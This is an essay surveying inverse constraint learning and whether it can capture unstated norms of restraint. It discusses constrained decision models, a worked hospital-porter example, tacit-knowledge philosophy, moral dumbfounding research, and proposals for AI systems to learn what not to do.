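# Whether inverse constraint learning can capture norms of restraint that humans cannot articulate

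## How constraints are inferred from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning is a group of machine-learning methods that infer what someone treats as off limits from how they behave. The methods start from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions from a person or system whose conduct is worth imitating, often called "the expert" in the technical literature. They compare these recordings with the behaviour that would have earned the most reward, a number that scores how well a task went. If the demonstrator passed up an easy gain, the methods attribute that to a constraint, which is a limit on behaviour. When the methods optimize using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error for reward, they are usually called inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

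*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a friend who comes into a kitchen to make toast or clean the dishes. The friend will not normally break any plates, whatever the chore, even though nobody mentioned them. A household robot scored only on how fast it makes toast isn't penalized for breaking plates, and its owner may well forget to write down a rule that a human helper would never have needed. The question is whether the robot could learn the rule by watching the friend.

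The plates are an easy case in that the friend could readily state the rule. Other norms of restraint are tacit: people follow them but cannot state them adequately. The hope is that inverse constraint learning can still capture these norms, since it uses only what the demonstrator does. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) describes constraint information as "tacitly contained" in an expert's recorded behaviour. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is similarly motivated by the view that people keep to constraints too numerous and complex for anyone to specify in full.

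### The constrained decision problem

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. It describes a task by its states s (where the robot is, where the plates are), its actions a, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. To these it adds a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a) and a threshold ε. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form. Without an extra term that encourages some randomness, it is:

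maximize over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to: E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

Here E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. If the cost function assigns 1 to breaking a plate and 0 to everything else, the second line caps the average discounted number of broken plates at ε.

If costs are never negative, setting the threshold ε to zero gives a hard constraint, such as never breaking a plate. A threshold above zero gives a soft constraint. Some runs may then exceed the threshold as long as the average stays under it, and even a very costly action is permissible if the chance of reaching it is small enough. It isn't obvious which kind of constraint a given norm resembles. "Don't read other people's letters" seems hard, while "don't interrupt too much" seems closer to soft. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar,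 Malik and colleagues (2020) consider only hard constraints, arguing that safety rules and physical laws often take that form.

Grouping safety rules with physical laws like this is standard. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a car that never goes above 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine can't. The model represents both facts as combinations of state and action that never occur. This matters for anyone interested in norms because the formalism does not distinguish forbidden actions from impossible ones.

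### Copying, inferring a reward and inferring a constraint

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator by training a learner directly on the action taken in each state. Liu and colleagues point out two weaknesses. Errors cascade, because a small error takes the learner to a state the demonstrator never visited, where a larger error is likely. The copied policy also transfers badly to an environment that works differently. For example, a robot that has memorized the friend's arm movements has learned little that helps it when the plates are stacked on the other side of the sink.

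Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations would be the best thing to do. It could record the plates as a heavy penalty, but an agent would still accept that penalty for a large enough gain. Liu and colleagues use a small example to show how a constraint differs. The shortest path to a goal passes through a certain state and earns 10. The next shortest avoids that state and earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes it. This behaviour could be explained by a ban on the state or by a penalty of, say, 1.5, which reduces the short path's reward to 8.5. If the setting changes so that the detour earns only 8, an agent with the ban still takes the detour, but an agent with the penalty takes the short path because 8.5 is more than 8.

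In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove that in some constrained problems, every reward function that inverse reinforcement learning could return has an optimal policy that breaks the constraint. For example, suppose a soft constraint allows a risky shortcut on up to a third of trips, and the best permissible policy takes it at random a third of the time. A reward function that makes this policy optimal must make taking the shortcut and avoiding it equally good. Taking the shortcut on every trip is then also optimal, although it breaks the constraint.

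### The inference loop

Anwar and colleagues observe that most tasks combine "do this" with "do not do that". The "do this" part is often easy to write as a reward, so they supply it and learn only the rest. In their cartoon example, an agent earns more the sooner it reaches a goal, and the lower of two bridges is the quicker route. In the real world there is a lion on the lower bridge, but the simulator where the agent trains has no lion. The demonstrator knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge.

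The loop starts with no prohibitions and trains a policy to maximize reward, and that policy crosses by the lower bridge. The demonstrator never does, so the learner forbids the lower bridge and trains again. If the next policy finds another route that the demonstrator never took, the learner forbids that route too, and continues until its behaviour matches the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues show the same process on a grid, where each round closes off one more region. The learner never finds out about the lion, so it ends up with a prohibition but no reason for it. This is a limitation, but it also makes the method look promising for norms that nobody can explain.

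For problems too large for a list of forbidden items, Anwar and colleagues use a neural network that assigns each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean permissible. Training raises the number for pairs in the demonstrations and lowers it for pairs the learner's latest policy produces.

Kim and colleagues treat constraint inference as a game between two players. One chooses a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The other chooses the constraint that penalizes the learner most relative to the demonstrator. If the true constraint is among the candidates, then with enough rounds the game yields a constraint under which the learner earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator, and any violation beyond the demonstrator's own shrinks towards zero. This guarantee covers the learner's behaviour on that task but, as Kim and colleagues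 acknowledge, doesn't show that the learner has found the true constraint. If two constraints differ only in states that the demonstrator never visits, the demonstrations give no grounds for choosing between them.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) justify the forbidding step with a short proof in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They assume that the demonstrator did as well as anyone could within the constraint, and that another course of action from the same point would have earned more, counting what a rule-abiding agent could still earn afterwards. If that course broke no rule, the demonstrator could have taken it and done better, which contradicts the first assumption. So it must break the constraint at some step, though the proof doesn't identify which one.

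Zhang and colleagues don't expect real demonstrators to be perfectly optimal, so they use the result as a rule of thumb. They make small random changes to the recorded actions inside a learned model of the environment, keep the variations that score higher than the original, and treat those as examples of forbidden conduct. This gives the learner examples of violations without any robot having to commit one. They tested the method in four simulated mazes, scoring the overlap between the inferred and the true unsafe regions, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.707, against 0.425 for an earlier method that had extra data which could include violations. The tests were limited to mazes with walls and a simulated demonstrator following a reward that the researchers had written themselves.

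### The assumption of a known reward

This inference requires a reward function to score the alternatives and determine whether the demonstrator could have earned more. Researchers usually treat the reward as known. Liu and colleagues explain this choice as a matter of identifiability: many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations, and fixing the reward leaves only the constraint to find.

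When the reward is assumed to be known, any motive it leaves out can appear in the results as a prohibition. For example, one driver may take the long way because the short road is closed to traffic, while another takes it for the scenery. If the assumed reward is "minimize distance", both drivers appear to be forbidden from using the short road. I think knowing the reward is the method's most demanding assumption for learning norms, because human motives are rarely available as a formula.

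Scobee and Sastry describe two sources for the reward, a generic goal such as "minimize time to the goal" or a set of demonstrations from before the constraint existed. They used the second approach with people walking across a room. They fitted a reward to walks over an empty floor and then looked for what changed once there was an obstacle. Most social norms offer no such baseline, because nobody has recordings of the same adults from before they learned the norms.

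The assumption that the reward is known remains common. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) includes it in the problem definition. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) treats rewards as observable and costs as hidden, and Zhang and colleagues list the assumption among their limitations. Lindner and colleagues call it often unrealistic and don't rely on it. They collect safe demonstrations with different, unknown rewards and restrict the learner to mixtures of the demonstrated behaviour. Any such mixture is safe because, if each policy stays under a cost limit, their average does too. Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to replaying old behaviour can't generalize in any meaningful way and may do very badly on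 a new task.

### A worked example with three routes

Scobee and Sastry turned the inference into a question of statistics: which set of prohibitions makes the demonstrations most probable? They assume a demonstrator who tends towards better-rewarded behaviour without always choosing the best. For a trajectory τ (one complete run through the task) with total reward R(τ), and a set of prohibitions C,

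P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if τ breaks nothing in C, and 0 otherwise.

Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that C allows, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. McPherson and colleagues later extended the approach to environments where outcomes are partly random.

For example, a hospital porter might have three routes to the same door. The route through a ward is quickest and has a return of 3, the corridor has a return of 2, and the route round the outside has a return of 1. In five demonstrations, the porter always takes the corridor.

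| Forbidden | Chance of the corridor on one trip | Likelihood of five corridor trips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.245 | 0.0009 |
| Outside | 0.269 | 0.0014 |
| Ward | 0.731 | 0.21 |
| Ward and outside | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding the ward multiplies the likelihood by about 238. We would want this inference, because the porter had a better route and never used it. But forbidding the outside route as well multiplies the likelihood again, by about 4.8, although the porter had no particular reason to go that way. Each time a prohibition removes a route that nobody took, the remaining routes become more probable. On likelihood alone, then, the best answer is always to forbid everything the demonstrations don't contain, as Scobee and Sastry point out.

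How strongly the unused outside route suggests a ban depends on how erratic the porter is. In the table, a porter barred only from the ward would go outside on 27% of trips, so avoiding that route five times in a row is mild evidence that it is banned. Multiplying all the returns by five models a porter who chooses the best route far more consistently. The ban on the outside route then improves the likelihood by only 3%, while the ban on the ward multiplies it by about 70 billion. When a careful optimizer avoids a bad option, an observer therefore learns almost nothing about whether that option is banned. The trouble is that the modeller also has to specify how consistent the porter is.

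A separate rule has to stop the list of prohibitions from growing. Scobee and Sastry add prohibitions one at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most probability from unobserved behaviour, and stop when the next one would improve the fit too little. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed distributions of trajectories match. In the porter example, the ban on the ward reduces the divergence by 1.09, and the ban on the outside route reduces it by a further 0.31. The threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments would accept both bans. A threshold of 0.5 would accept only the ban on the ward.

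The alternative is to penalise each prohibition. In Liu and colleagues' version, a set of prohibitions scores the logarithm of the probability it removes, minus a fixed α for each prohibition. With any α above roughly 0.13, the method does not infer that the porter is forbidden to go outside. Anwar and colleagues add a similar term to their neural network to favour the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. This preference for simple explanations seems sensible, but neither the threshold nor α is derived from anything the porter did.

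With these settings, the method can miss real prohibitions or infer false ones. When Scobee and Sastry ran it on a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, it missed a real prohibition on one diagonal move, because the move was so unhelpful that demonstrators would rarely have made it even if it were allowed. Lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations each produced more false prohibitions. In the walking experiment, with 16 volunteers, the method correctly found an obstacle in the middle of the floor but also marked three spots that were clear.

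False prohibitions persist in newer work, although demonstrations of more varied tasks can reduce them. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) estimate rewards and shared constraints together. This relaxes the assumption that rewards are known, but their method keeps the one-at-a-time search and the stopping threshold. They tested it on 20 trajectories from two simulated travellers, one who liked grass and one who liked rocks, with water forbidden to both. The method marked the water tiles as forbidden, but also several dry tiles that neither traveller had crossed.

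## Kinds of norm that people follow but cannot state

People can fail to state a norm in four different ways, and the hospital porter from the worked example could show all of them. He would never leave a bed across a fire door, and would say so at once if asked, but he forgot to mention it when he trained a new colleague. He knows how firmly to hold a confused patient who is trying to climb off a trolley, and he can describe times when someone held too hard, but he can't say how hard is too hard. He had never thought about the fact that porters don't whistle outside the mortuary until a new one did it and everyone in the corridor winced. He has also never noticed that he always walks round to where a patient can see him before he touches the bed.

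All four count as norms he "cannot articulate" in the loose sense. But someone could write down the fire door rule in a few seconds, while probably no one could write one for the right amount of force.

### Norms that go without saying

Economists and lawyers have long studied norms like the one about the fire door, because contracts depend on them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

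They give several reasons for such gaps. The parties may not foresee every circumstance, or may decide that working out another clause isn't worth the trouble. They may be unable to describe something unambiguously, which is the porter's difficulty with force. They may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting a court with better information to fill it later. What the norm requires may then not be settled yet, so even a perfect observer of the parties couldn't discover it.

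Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a worker who earns a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room. Her contract doesn't mention vases, and there were none when she signed it. When a vase appears in her path, she walks round it, but a robot whose reward counts only boxes would knock it over. They explain the difference by implied terms, which are obligations that a contract contains although nobody wrote them in. The worker interprets her contract using the unwritten norms of her community, and expects that if she breaks the vase she may have to pay for it, lose the job, face criticism or feel ashamed.

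A designer can easily write down "don't break the vase," but would need a similar rule for everything else that might turn up in the room. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that building a community's particular norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They would rather have machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn. They distinguish this from learning an individual's preferences, because a norm is a durable pattern across a group. On that view, recordings of one careful worker are only indirect evidence of the norm she is following.

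### Knowing more than one can tell

The porter's sense of how hard to hold a patient is closer to what the philosopher Michael Polanyi meant by "we can know more than we can tell" (*The Tacit Dimension*, 1966). The usual example is recognizing a face, since most people can pick out a friend in a crowd without being able to say which features they go by.

Polanyi also held that all knowledge depends on tacit knowledge. If he is right, a written rule never removes the need for judgment, because someone still has to recognize when it applies. A hospital can tell its porters to use "the minimum necessary force", but a new porter who can't yet judge how much force is necessary will learn little from the phrase.

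In a lecture published in 1945, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing that certain things are true. If acting intelligently always meant consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule intelligently would require another rule, and so on without end. Tact, fair dealing and restraint in the use of force look like know-how in this sense. People with this know-how can teach it through examples, although some philosophers doubt that any finite set of examples settles what to do in the next case.

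It doesn't follow that nobody could write such knowledge down. The sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps it unspoken:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to human bodies and brains. Cyclists can't explain how they balance, but scientists could in principle work it out.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do, and Collins sees no way to make it fully explicit.

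The fire door is a relational case. The porter's grip is partly somatic and partly collective. A laboratory could measure how hard he held the patient, but whether he held too hard depends on what patients, relatives and colleagues accept.

The ban on whistling is also collective, but it may be easier to write down than Collins's category suggests. Grammarians have stated many rules that native speakers follow without knowing them, even if no grammar is complete and usage keeps changing. An outsider who spent a month in the hospital could probably write "porters don't whistle near the mortuary", though perhaps not the general rule about respect behind it. Anyone watching the porter could describe in a sentence how he approaches a bed, though he would find it hard to do so himself.

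### Moral dumbfounding

Psychologists have tried to elicit moral judgments in the laboratory that people cannot justify. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) introduced the term for what happens when people stubbornly hold to a moral judgment, puzzled that they have no reasons to support it. In the best-known story from the study, an adult brother and sister have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory cooks and eats a piece of a donated body. The researchers wrote both stories so that nobody comes to harm.

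Lecture slides also called *Moral Dumbfounding* quote the manuscript's account of the other tasks. Participants considered whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, a dilemma the researchers expected people to reason about. The researchers also asked them to drink juice after a sterilized cockroach had been in it, and to sign a paper selling their soul for two dollars. The experimenter argued against whatever answer each participant gave.

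At first 20% of participants said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and only 32% did after the arguments. Participants made more declarations such as "It's just wrong to do that!" about the siblings than about Heinz, and more often said that they couldn't explain themselves. The evidence is thin for such a famous result, because the sample was about 30 students and, as McHugh (2018) notes in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, the study never appeared in peer-reviewed form.

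Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that the students had reasons all along but stopped giving them because of the interview. They first asked 24 undergraduates to rate the story's believability from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings' relationship wouldn't suffer averaged about 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences for anyone close to the events averaged 20.

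They then repeated the interview with 28 undergraduates, of whom 21 condemned the act. Fifteen of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out this inconsistency, most of the students they asked said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm occurred.

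In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object. Of 53 undergraduates, 14 believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when nobody gets hurt. Four of the 14 had still condemned the siblings. In follow-up interviews, one of the four changed her judgment, one changed her principle, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

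That count is probably too low. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, point out that confronting the four students with their inconsistencies put social pressure on them. They also argue that agreeing with a reason when a researcher offers it doesn't show that the reason produced the judgment. When they excluded only people who had both endorsed a reason and put it into words themselves, they found dumbfounding again. Few participants in their second study articulated the harm principle, endorsed it and applied it consistently to other cases.

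Dumbfounding rates in later work fall between the two extremes. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) found rates of 20% and 16% in two computer-based studies, or 32% and 24% when counting unsupported declarations as well. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023) found, in a study with 1,686 participants, that an additional mental burden led people to give fewer reasons and increased dumbfounding, but didn't change their judgments.

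The people in these studies could state the norm, which limits what the studies show about tacit norms. In the repeated interviews by Royzman and colleagues, six students began with bare declarations such as "It's immoral", but when asked to elaborate, all six gave a coherent rule, for instance that incest is inherently immoral. Dumbfounded people lack a justification for the norm, and inverse constraint learning doesn't supply one either, as the example of the lion on the bridge showed.

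Justifications still matter in unfamiliar cases. Someone who objects to incest because it damages families may not object to a relationship between half-siblings who first met at sixty, but someone who objects to incest in itself will. If Royzman and colleagues are right, people could state much of what they know if they were asked better questions, so there is less need to infer it from behaviour. If McHugh and colleagues are right, the reasons people endorse poorly predict how they will judge the next case, so there is more reason to learn their norms from what they do.

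### Why norms of restraint are a hard case

In 1985 the Japanese company Matsushita began developing a home bread maker but couldn't get the kneading right. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of a hotel in Osaka. She noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it, and the engineers found a way to make the machine do the same. Tanaka could pick up this tacit knowledge by observation because the twist was a movement she could see. A norm of restraint is harder to learn this way because it concerns something that doesn't happen. At any moment there were countless things the baker wasn't doing, and almost none of them were forbidden by a norm.

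Many norms of restraint are also matters of degree. Holding a patient, bargaining hard and criticizing a colleague's work are all permissible until they go too far. People are often better at comparing two cases than at saying where the limit is. A constraint with a numerical threshold, like the ε in the constrained decision problem, can represent such a limit, but it requires an exact figure that the people who follow the norm may never have settled on. Two experienced porters might place the limit at slightly different points without either being wrong.

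Context can move the limit or reverse the norm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show this by varying the story of the vase. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and nobody cares about broken vases, the worker should go straight through. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery, perhaps she should go round it after all. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also cite research showing that children understand between the ages of two and three that rules can depend on context.

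A constraint learner can represent these differences only if its description of the situation includes them. If the recordings show the boxes but not what is in them, workers will avoid the vase on some days and smash it on others for no apparent reason. The learner may then infer only a weak constraint against breaking vases, or none.

Even when the contents of the boxes are included, two accounts fit the behavior of the worker who breaks the vase to save patients. She might be following a ban with an exception for emergencies, or she might be treating the broken vase as a loss that the patients' lives outweigh. The detour was ambiguous in the same way, because either a ban or a penalty could explain it.

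### Where each kind of norm changes behaviour

To test whether recordings could reveal a norm, we can ask in which situations the same porter, with the same aims but without the norm, would act differently. In those situations the constraint is binding, meaning it stops him from choosing something that would otherwise serve him better. Recordings of any other situation contain little or no evidence of the norm.

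The norm about the fire door passes the test on busy days. When every bay is full and the porter is in a hurry, the space in front of the door is the most convenient place for a bed, but he pushes the bed further on. If the learner assumes that he wants to finish his deliveries quickly, it can infer that he gave up time to do this. On a quiet day he leaves the bed in an empty bay, as he would have done without the norm. The learner could therefore learn this norm well from recordings that include some busy shifts.

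The porter's limit on force changes what he does only when a patient struggles and a firmer hold would end the struggle sooner. Only recordings of these struggles are useful, and even they are hard to interpret. If he always used as much force as the norm allowed, his firmest hold would mark the limit. But a gentle porter stops well short of it, so his recordings show only amounts of force that he found acceptable.

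The norm against whistling outside the mortuary affects only a porter who would otherwise whistle there. If a learner scores him on delivery times, whistling gains him nothing, so its absence is no more informative than the absence of any other pointless act. Bystanders wincing when a newcomer whistles would be better evidence, but demonstrations normally record only the demonstrator, so someone would have to record the bystanders' reactions as well.

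Without noticing it, the porter takes a few extra steps whenever the shortest path to a bed would bring him up behind the patient. A learner could detect this pattern quite easily without asking him anything, but establishing that it's a norm is harder. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that people treat departures from a rule, unlike departures from a mere habit, as grounds for criticism. If no one in the hospital would object to a porter who approached from behind, the learner has found only this porter's habit, not a norm for porters.

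By this test, some of the strongest norms are among the hardest to learn from behaviour. Staff in a pathology laboratory work near donated bodies every day and, unlike the woman in the story, don't eat them. Hardly any of them want to, so they would not appear to be passing up a gain under any realistic account of their aims. Recordings of the same staff could reveal a much weaker norm, such as not taking a colleague's lunch from the fridge, because hungry staff would gain from taking it.

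## The argument that behaviour conveys unstated prohibitions

The porter who walks round to where a patient can see him is a good case for learning norms from recordings, because they show extra steps that he has never noticed taking. The hopeful argument for inverse constraint learning generalizes from cases like this:

1. The norm shapes what the demonstrator does, whether or not the demonstrator can state it.
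2. In some of the recorded situations, the demonstrator could have earned more reward by breaking the norm.
3. The learner knows what the reward was and which options were open.
4. The best explanation of the reward that the demonstrator gave up is a prohibition.
5. That prohibition carries over to new tasks.

If all five premises hold, a robot that has learned from the porter's rounds will also approach patients from the front when it brings their lunch, even though nobody has stated the rule. None of the premises requires the demonstrator to be able to state the norm, so the argument covers tacit norms as well as ones people could easily write down.

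The objection that avoiding something doesn't show it is forbidden targets premises 2 and 4. People avoid many things that would gain them nothing, and others for reasons unrelated to any rule. Habit is a problem for premise 4 in particular, since a habit can add as many steps to the porter's route as a principle can. The objection about far stronger optimizers targets premises 3 and 5. A person may pass up an option that would benefit her because she couldn't have carried it out or never thought of it, and a system that searches more widely will reach situations that no demonstration resembles.

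Premise 4 also depends on which other explanations the learner considers. The short proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes a demonstrator who makes no mistakes, so a prohibition is the only explanation left. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) drops that assumption and presents a model that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together from its movements around a simple grid. Once false beliefs and biases are possible, a few actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences. A porter who walks past a shorter corridor may be obeying a rule, or he may believe the corridor is still closed for painting. In such cases the model gives a range of explanations, much as people do. That seems the right response to the evidence, but a robot still has to decide whether to use the corridor.

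### Why learning what not to do might be enough

Rohin Shah, a computer scientist who worked on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, divides the problem of teaching AI systems what people want into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He expects ordinary AI research to keep making progress on what to do. In his view, catastrophe happens when a system doesn't know what not to do, so safety research should concentrate on that.

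Shah requires such a system only to avoid mistakes so bad that nobody gets the chance to build a better one. People would stay in charge and use it as a tool, and it wouldn't have to share their values. If they later wanted a system that pursued those values without supervision, they would have time to work out what the values were.

Shah also thinks that norms are easier to learn than values. People don't know their own values well, so far as they have settled values at all, but most learn their society's norms competently. Children learn not to litter and not to take other people's things. Researchers can also test a system against norms that everybody already knows, but they have no agreed list of human values to test it against. Shah compares learning norms only with learning values in full, and doesn't claim that it is easier than other approaches to safety, such as building systems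 that let people correct them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, whose work on incomplete contracts Shah draws on, argue that an AI system will need to follow norms to act on human values. Shah goes further, suggesting that following norms may be enough to avoid catastrophe. That depends on which norms the system learns. Some of the strongest norms rarely stop people from doing something they want to do, so a system trained on recordings of ordinary work may learn the minor norms but miss the ones that would prevent a catastrophe.

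Shah himself says it isn't obvious how to express norm-following as an optimization problem, which makes it hard to combine with current AI methods. He also expects that powerful AI would probably bring new technologies quickly, and the norms might have to change just as fast. If they stay fixed, he thinks a capable system is very likely to find a harmful plan they don't cover.

In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) has since made adapting to change central to her own position, arguing that AI systems should follow a society's norms as they develop and that static documents such as constitutions are not enough. A fixed set of demonstrations is static too. If a hospital changes how its staff restrain patients, a model trained on last year's recordings will learn the old limit.

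### What an unbroken vase reveals

Shah also helped develop a way of learning what not to do without any recordings of behaviour. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking about the room for some time. If she hadn't cared about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

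The algorithm turns this into a calculation. It considers different reward functions that Alice might have had, described by a list of weights θ for things like broken vases and carpets. For each one, it adds up the probability of every past that could have led to the state of the room today, s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = sum of P(past | θ) over all pasts that end in s₀

The robot then looks for the weights that make the room's current state most probable. An intact vase is unlikely if Alice was indifferent to vases, so the weight on broken vases becomes negative. The weight on walking on carpets affects the probability much less, because the room would look the same whether or not Alice minded it. The robot learns a penalty rather than a ban, so it would still break the vase for a large enough reward.

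Shah and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of avoiding damage in a set of small simulated rooms. In one room, a toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot that minimized all changes to the room immediately broke the train to stop it moving. In another, Alice has used one of her two batteries to keep the train running. Methods that penalize side effects counted use of the second battery as damage, and let the train stop when the robot's instructions didn't mention it. The new method inferred from the missing battery that Alice wanted the train to run, and its robot put in the second battery.

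The method failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would sensibly have taken. Given her starting point, she would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so her behaviour gave the method no evidence that she did, and its robot walked through the vase. Premise 2 fails here because Alice had nothing to gain by breaking the vase. Withholding her starting point made the robot avoid the vase, because the method then also accounted for routes on which she would have met it.

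Another result is more encouraging for learning what not to do. The algorithm has to assume how long Alice had been in the room. When the assumed time was too long, the algorithm still inferred correctly what the robot should avoid, because a vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence that somebody is taking care. But it became worse at inferring what Alice wanted done, because picking only two apples in a longer time suggests that she didn't want apples very much.

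These experiments relied on hand-picked features and complete knowledge of how each room worked, assumptions that Shah and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) generalises the idea by treating the state of a place as a choice people made from all the states it could have been in, so a learner can interpret it as it would any other choice.

For norms of restraint, the state in which people leave a place has an advantage over recordings of one person. If every fire door in a crowded hospital is clear at the end of a busy night, the whole staff has contributed to that evidence, which brings it closer to evidence of a shared norm. But it can reveal only norms that leave a physical trace when broken. It couldn't reveal a norm against whistling outside the mortuary, because whistling doesn't change how the corridor looks.

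As a larger-scale example, Shah and colleagues say their method would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because the oxygen is there in spite of what people do, not because of it. They say this limitation matters little for a household robot but may matter for more capable systems.

### A guarantee that doesn't require finding the norm

The game that Kim and colleagues describe gives the hopeful argument its firmest mathematical support. Let J(π, f) be the average total of a quantity f that a policy π accumulates over a run of T steps. Let π_E be the demonstrator's policy, r the reward and F the set of candidate constraints. The learner's problem is then:

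maximize over π: J(π, r)

subject to: J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every c in F

The learner should maximise its reward without incurring a higher cost than the demonstrator under any candidate constraint. Its cost then also stays within the demonstrator's under the true constraint c*, whichever candidate that is.

In each round of the game, the policy player looks for the best-rewarded policy that costs no more than the demonstrator's under the proposed constraint. The constraint player then reviews all the policies so far and proposes the constraint that best separates them from the demonstrator, with an extra term to keep its choices stable. Theorem 3.1 states that at least one of the proposed constraints leads to a policy π with

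J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r) and J(π, c*) ≤ J(π_E, c*) + ε̄T

Here ε̄ is the constraint player's average regret, which is how far its proposals fell short, per round and per step, of the best single constraint in hindsight. If the player uses a suitable method to choose constraints, ε̄ shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. For example, if a run lasts 100 steps, ε̄ is 0.001 and each broken plate counts as a violation of size 1, the learner breaks on average at most one more plate than the demonstrator in every ten runs.

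The demonstrator's policy always meets the cost limit, because the limit is the demonstrator's own cost. The best policy within the limit must therefore earn at least as much reward as the demonstrator did. In each round, the learner's policy costs no more than the demonstrator's under the constraint proposed in that round. The constraint player's proposals come within ε̄T, on average, of the best constraint in hindsight, so the learner's average excess cost under that best constraint is at most ε̄T. The true constraint was one of the candidates, so the average excess cost under it cannot be higher. At least one round's policy must therefore have an excess cost of at most ε̄T under the true constraint.

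A learner can behave safely without knowing the true constraint exactly. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to run forwards within a limit on its speed or position. When they added random noise to the demonstrator's actions, the learner didn't recover the limit exactly, but it still earned more reward than the demonstrator and was just as safe.

This version of the hope requires the least. The learner doesn't have to identify the norm, nobody has to state it, and the demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal. Even premise 4 is unnecessary for the demonstrated task, because the learner only has to behave acceptably under every candidate explanation that takes the form of a constraint, without deciding why the demonstrator gave up the reward.

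But the true constraint has to be among the candidates, and this is hard to check for a tacit norm. The learner recovered the ant's speed limit from noise-free demonstrations, but the researchers had restricted it to linear functions of the ant's velocity. Nobody can narrow the search like that for a norm they can't describe. A neural network allows far more candidates, but can still leave out the right kind. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticize the use of inverse reinforcement learning to teach values, partly because simple models of behaviour miss the temporal side of norms. For example, a nurse shouldn't discuss a diagnosis with relatives before the patient has heard it. A cost attached to single states and actions can represent that norm only if the state includes a record of who already knows.

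The guarantee also covers only the task that the demonstrator performed. In the porter example, one candidate constraint forbids the route through the ward, and another forbids both that route and the one round the outside. For deliveries to the usual door, both lead to the corridor, and either would satisfy the theorem. If the hospital opened a new building that porters could reach only through the ward or round the outside, a robot with the first constraint would go round the outside, while a robot with the second would refuse to deliver there.

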